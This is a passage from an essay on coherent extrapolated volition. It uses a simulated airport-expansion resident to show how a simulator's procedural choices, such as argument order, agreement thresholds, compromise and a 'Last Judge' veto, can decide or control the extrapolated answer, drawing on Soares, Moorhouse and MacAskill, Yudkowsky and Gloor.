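When half the runs start with jobs and half with noise, 67 per cent end in support of expansion. When 90 per cent start with noise, only 40 per cent end in support. The resident, the arguments and the way she responds to them are the same in both cases. A majority of runs end in support whenever more than a quarter of them start with jobs, so whoever sets that share decides which answer gets the majority.

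A simulator who tries to be fair by using equal numbers of runs must still choose what to equalise. Suppose the briefing contains one argument about jobs and four about noise, and only the topic of the first argument affects where she ends up. If each topic comes first in half the runs, 67 per cent of runs support expansion. If each of the five arguments is equally likely to come first, jobs come first in a fifth of runs and support falls to 47 per cent. Under the second method, someone could therefore change the result by splitting one long argument about noise into four short ones.

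More computing power doesn't help with this. A million runs would estimate the 67 per cent to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but only for the chosen mix. The figure is the share of a particular set of simulated residents who ended up in favour, not the probability that expansion is right or a measure of how strongly the resident favours it.

### Would better conditions bring the runs together?

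The mix wouldn't matter if every run ended in the same place. Nate Soares (2022) hopes for something like this in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*. He thinks a small group of AI developers may have to take actions that affect everyone's future, and that they should then hand the future over to a process that lets values keep developing. If they do this properly, he writes, it shouldn't matter who they are, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well". An attractor is a state that a process moves toward from many starting points. Soares guesses that extrapolating his own volition would give much the same result as extrapolating everyone's, for instance because his extrapolated self might choose to consult everyone else.

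This has some merit. Fred's mistake about the diamond disappears once he learns the facts, and many moral disagreements probably depend on mistakes of fact or logic that better reasoners would not make. One commenter on Soares's post expects people to converge on whether slavery is wrong, but not on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. The second kind of disagreement is harmless because people can choose for themselves.

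Some questions are about neither obvious wrongs nor private tastes, such as how many people there should be, or whether it would be wrong to create digital minds that enjoy servitude. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who raise both questions in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years, from different starting points and with different methods. They don't expect all of these reflections to reach the same conclusions.

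Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that we can infer much from present agreement. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot, in any direction, are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. For example, people who think a good life consists of pleasure and those who think it consists of satisfied preferences both value health today, since health helps with both. If technology could make a life nearly perfect by either standard, the two ideal lives might have little in common.

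Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. If two people start together and each takes n steps of equal length in random directions, the typical distance between them is about √(2n) steps. They are typically 14 steps apart after 100 steps and 141 apart after 10,000, so they diverge more the longer they reflect. But if something pulls both of them a tenth of the way back toward a common point before each random step, the typical distance never exceeds about three steps. People who hope for an attractor and people who fear divergence are therefore making different assumptions about whether reflection contains such a pull, and whether it draws everyone toward the same point. Separate groups of real people have agreed on broad directions, which is some evidence of a pull, but they have disagreed on specific choices, which suggests that the pull may be weak or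 may not apply to every question.

Even if all the runs agreed, they might do so because of something the simulator gave them all, such as the same slanted adviser. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post argues that no procedure for developing people's values is neutral, because there are many ways to extrapolate the same people and the choice between them reflects the values of whoever makes it. This participant doesn't think that is a serious problem, so long as people admit it and choose well. Still, this lack of neutrality means that convergence is convincing only if it appears across procedures that differ in the ways most likely to matter, including the adviser, the company people keep and the idea of what counts as better thinking.

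### Acting only on what the runs share

A more cautious simulator could require nearly all runs, rather than just a majority, to reach a conclusion before acting on it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes a version of this, in which the AI needs more agreement to steer people toward a particular future than to prevent something. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, also has the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. Nearly everyone might agree, for example, that they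 don't want to be turned into paperclips.

In the airport example, a rule that requires 90 per cent agreement makes the result harder to manipulate, but expansion still passes if at least 85 per cent of the runs start with jobs. The simulator could prevent this by requiring 90 per cent agreement within each kind of run. Expansion would then fail whatever the mix, because only a third of the runs that start with noise support it.

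The strongest objection is that someone still has to decide which kinds of run to include. Expansion passes if the simulator leaves out the runs that start with noise, but perhaps nothing passes if the simulator includes runs in which the resident is drugged or brainwashed. Nearly everyone would exclude brainwashing, but it is less clear whether to exclude a very persuasive novel or ten years in a monastery. The simulator could use another procedure to choose the runs, but someone would have to choose that procedure too, and so on without end.

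Inaction isn't neutral either. If the runs disagree about the airport and the AI leaves it as it is, the opponents of expansion get what they want. A strict requirement for agreement favours whatever already exists, including arrangements that nobody would choose starting afresh. Two days after writing his own rules on how much agreement the AI should require, Yudkowsky worried that they would create too much inertia and decided that they might not belong in the initial design.

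There may also be too few shared conclusions to guide an AI for long. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine listing the priorities of two moral views. Both lists might start with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but they differ further down, and the future that is nearly best on one view may rule out the one that is nearly best on the other.

This still seems the most promising reply for preventing disasters. A conclusion that survives hundreds of deliberately varied procedures doesn't depend much on any single choice, and people can agree to exclude brainwashing without agreeing on exactly where persuasion becomes illegitimate. The reply is much less useful for deciding what to build once the disasters have been avoided.

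### Combining different endpoints

If the endpoints differ, the simulator could give some weight to each. Suppose the town splits a budget between expanding the airport and reducing its noise, and each side gets a share equal to its share of the runs. When the proportion of runs that start with jobs falls from 26 to 24 per cent, the majority switches, but the division of the budget changes by only 1.3 percentage points. Proportional division therefore makes small accidents matter much less. It can't help with an indivisible choice, such as whether to build a single runway.

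Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if a very good future is a narrow target, the most likely route to it is partial agreement combined with trade and compromise. In their account, people or groups with different views would bring their own resources to the negotiation. A simulated endpoint has no money, votes or land, so the simulator would decide how much bargaining power it has. The simulator could give every run the same power, but the result would then depend again on the mix of runs.

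Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that compromise through bargaining between moral views is vulnerable to threats and extortion, since one side may gain by threatening to do something the other considers terrible. Whoever runs the simulation could ban threats between the simulated parties, but would have to decide what counts as one. For example, refusing to help might be a threat or simply a way of declining an offer.

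When the simulator combines many people's wishes, the result can also depend on whether it does so before or after extrapolating them. In the online discussion *CEV*, one participant suggests working out humanity's shared wishes first and then extrapolating them. Suppose three residents rate expansion at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and reflection moves any rating above 0.5 up to 1 and any rating below it down to 0. If the simulator averages first, the group starts at 0.57 and ends at 1. If each resident reflects first, they end at 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.33. Averaging first treats the group as a single mind, while reflecting separately ignores what the residents might learn from one another. Yudkowsky wants the AI to simulate people growing up together, which avoids both problems but requires assumptions about who meets whom.

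### Letting the person choose the procedure

The simulator could also ask the resident how she wants to be simulated. If she chose to hear about jobs first, she would have less reason to complain that someone else had decided for her. Yudkowsky's proposal includes a version of this, in which the programmers choose only an "initial dynamic" that then works out what procedure people would want in its place.

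Most people have never thought about which simulation of themselves to trust, so their choice may depend on how someone describes the options. If it does, the person describing the options can influence the answer, just as the person running the simulation could.

The simulator may have less influence if the person makes some of the choices herself. If the simulator sets the order of arguments, the chance that the resident supports expansion is either 100 or 33 per cent, a difference of 67 points. If she chooses the order instead, the simulator can still affect her choice by deciding which option to describe first. Say she picks jobs first 60 per cent of the time when that option is described first, and 40 per cent of the time when it is described last. The simulator's influence over her answer then falls to 0.2 × 67, or about 13 points. If she also chooses the order of the descriptions,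 and the way that choice is presented shifts it by 20 points too, the influence falls below 3 points. Even an endless series of choices doesn't have to leave the simulator with significant influence, if the person mostly decides the matter at each stage.

However, the influence may not shrink. Hearing about jobs first might convince the resident that economic questions should always come first, while hearing about noise first might convince her to start with health. She would then endorse whichever procedure she had gone through, so asking her afterwards would not show the simulator which was better. Yudkowsky accepts that different initial dynamics might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He suggests that the AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one stands out. If none does, he is content with any that makes the future a good place to live. But people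 who disagree about what makes a good place to live may not find that acceptable.

She could also decide in advance which convictions no simulation may change. Gloor points out that someone may reasonably trust her firmest moral convictions more than her ability to design a sequence of virtual experiments. Her conclusions would then depend less on the path the simulation happened to take, but she would also be less able to discover that one of those convictions was wrong. Gloor thinks no single balance is correct for everyone. Even if each person can choose her own, a group still needs a way to agree on one procedure.

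### Influence and control

So far, "deciding the answer" has meant both influencing it and controlling it. A simulator influences the answer if different choices would have led to a different one, and controls it if they can use those choices to get a particular answer. Someone who kicks a stone down a mountain influences where it lands but usually can't control it.

Yudkowsky admits that the programmers would have a lot of influence, but thinks a bird singing outside their window might have as much. If the program's random numbers mattered, he jokes, he would pick them by rolling dice and then auction the dice. His point is that nobody has a reason to fight over a choice whose consequences nobody can foresee.

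But some of the choices on the simulator's list, such as a one-sided adviser or panel of experts, have foreseeable effects. A simulator can tilt a million years of reflection in a general direction without predicting the details.

Being able to see the answer before acting on it also gives the simulator control over it. Suppose he wants an answer that comes up in only 5 per cent of runs and doesn't know how to produce it deliberately. If he discards every other result and tries again, up to 50 runs in all, he has a 92 per cent chance of getting it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This complicates a safeguard Yudkowsky considers, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. If a no ends the project for good, the judge can prevent a disaster but can do little to select the future he prefers. But if the programmers can adjust the system and ask again, he could keep refusing until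 he gets almost any outcome that some run might reach.

Simulators could limit their own control by publishing the procedure before running it, drawing the remaining choices by lot and restricting the number of attempts. But a strict limit on attempts would stop honest simulators from correcting a serious mistake, so they would have to say in advance what counts as one. They would also still influence which options enter the lottery. And if the lottery settled whether the resident "really" supports the airport, she might reasonably object that the answer came from chance rather than her values.

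Yudkowsky suggests a way to test a procedure for bias. He asks what advice he would give to programmers whose values he detests, if they honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and then tries to follow that advice himself. He couldn't tell them to adopt his own morality, because they would refuse, so both sides must be able to accept the advice without knowing whom it would favour. This should rule out procedures that someone has chosen for the answer they give. But several procedures could pass the test, and they might lead to different answers.
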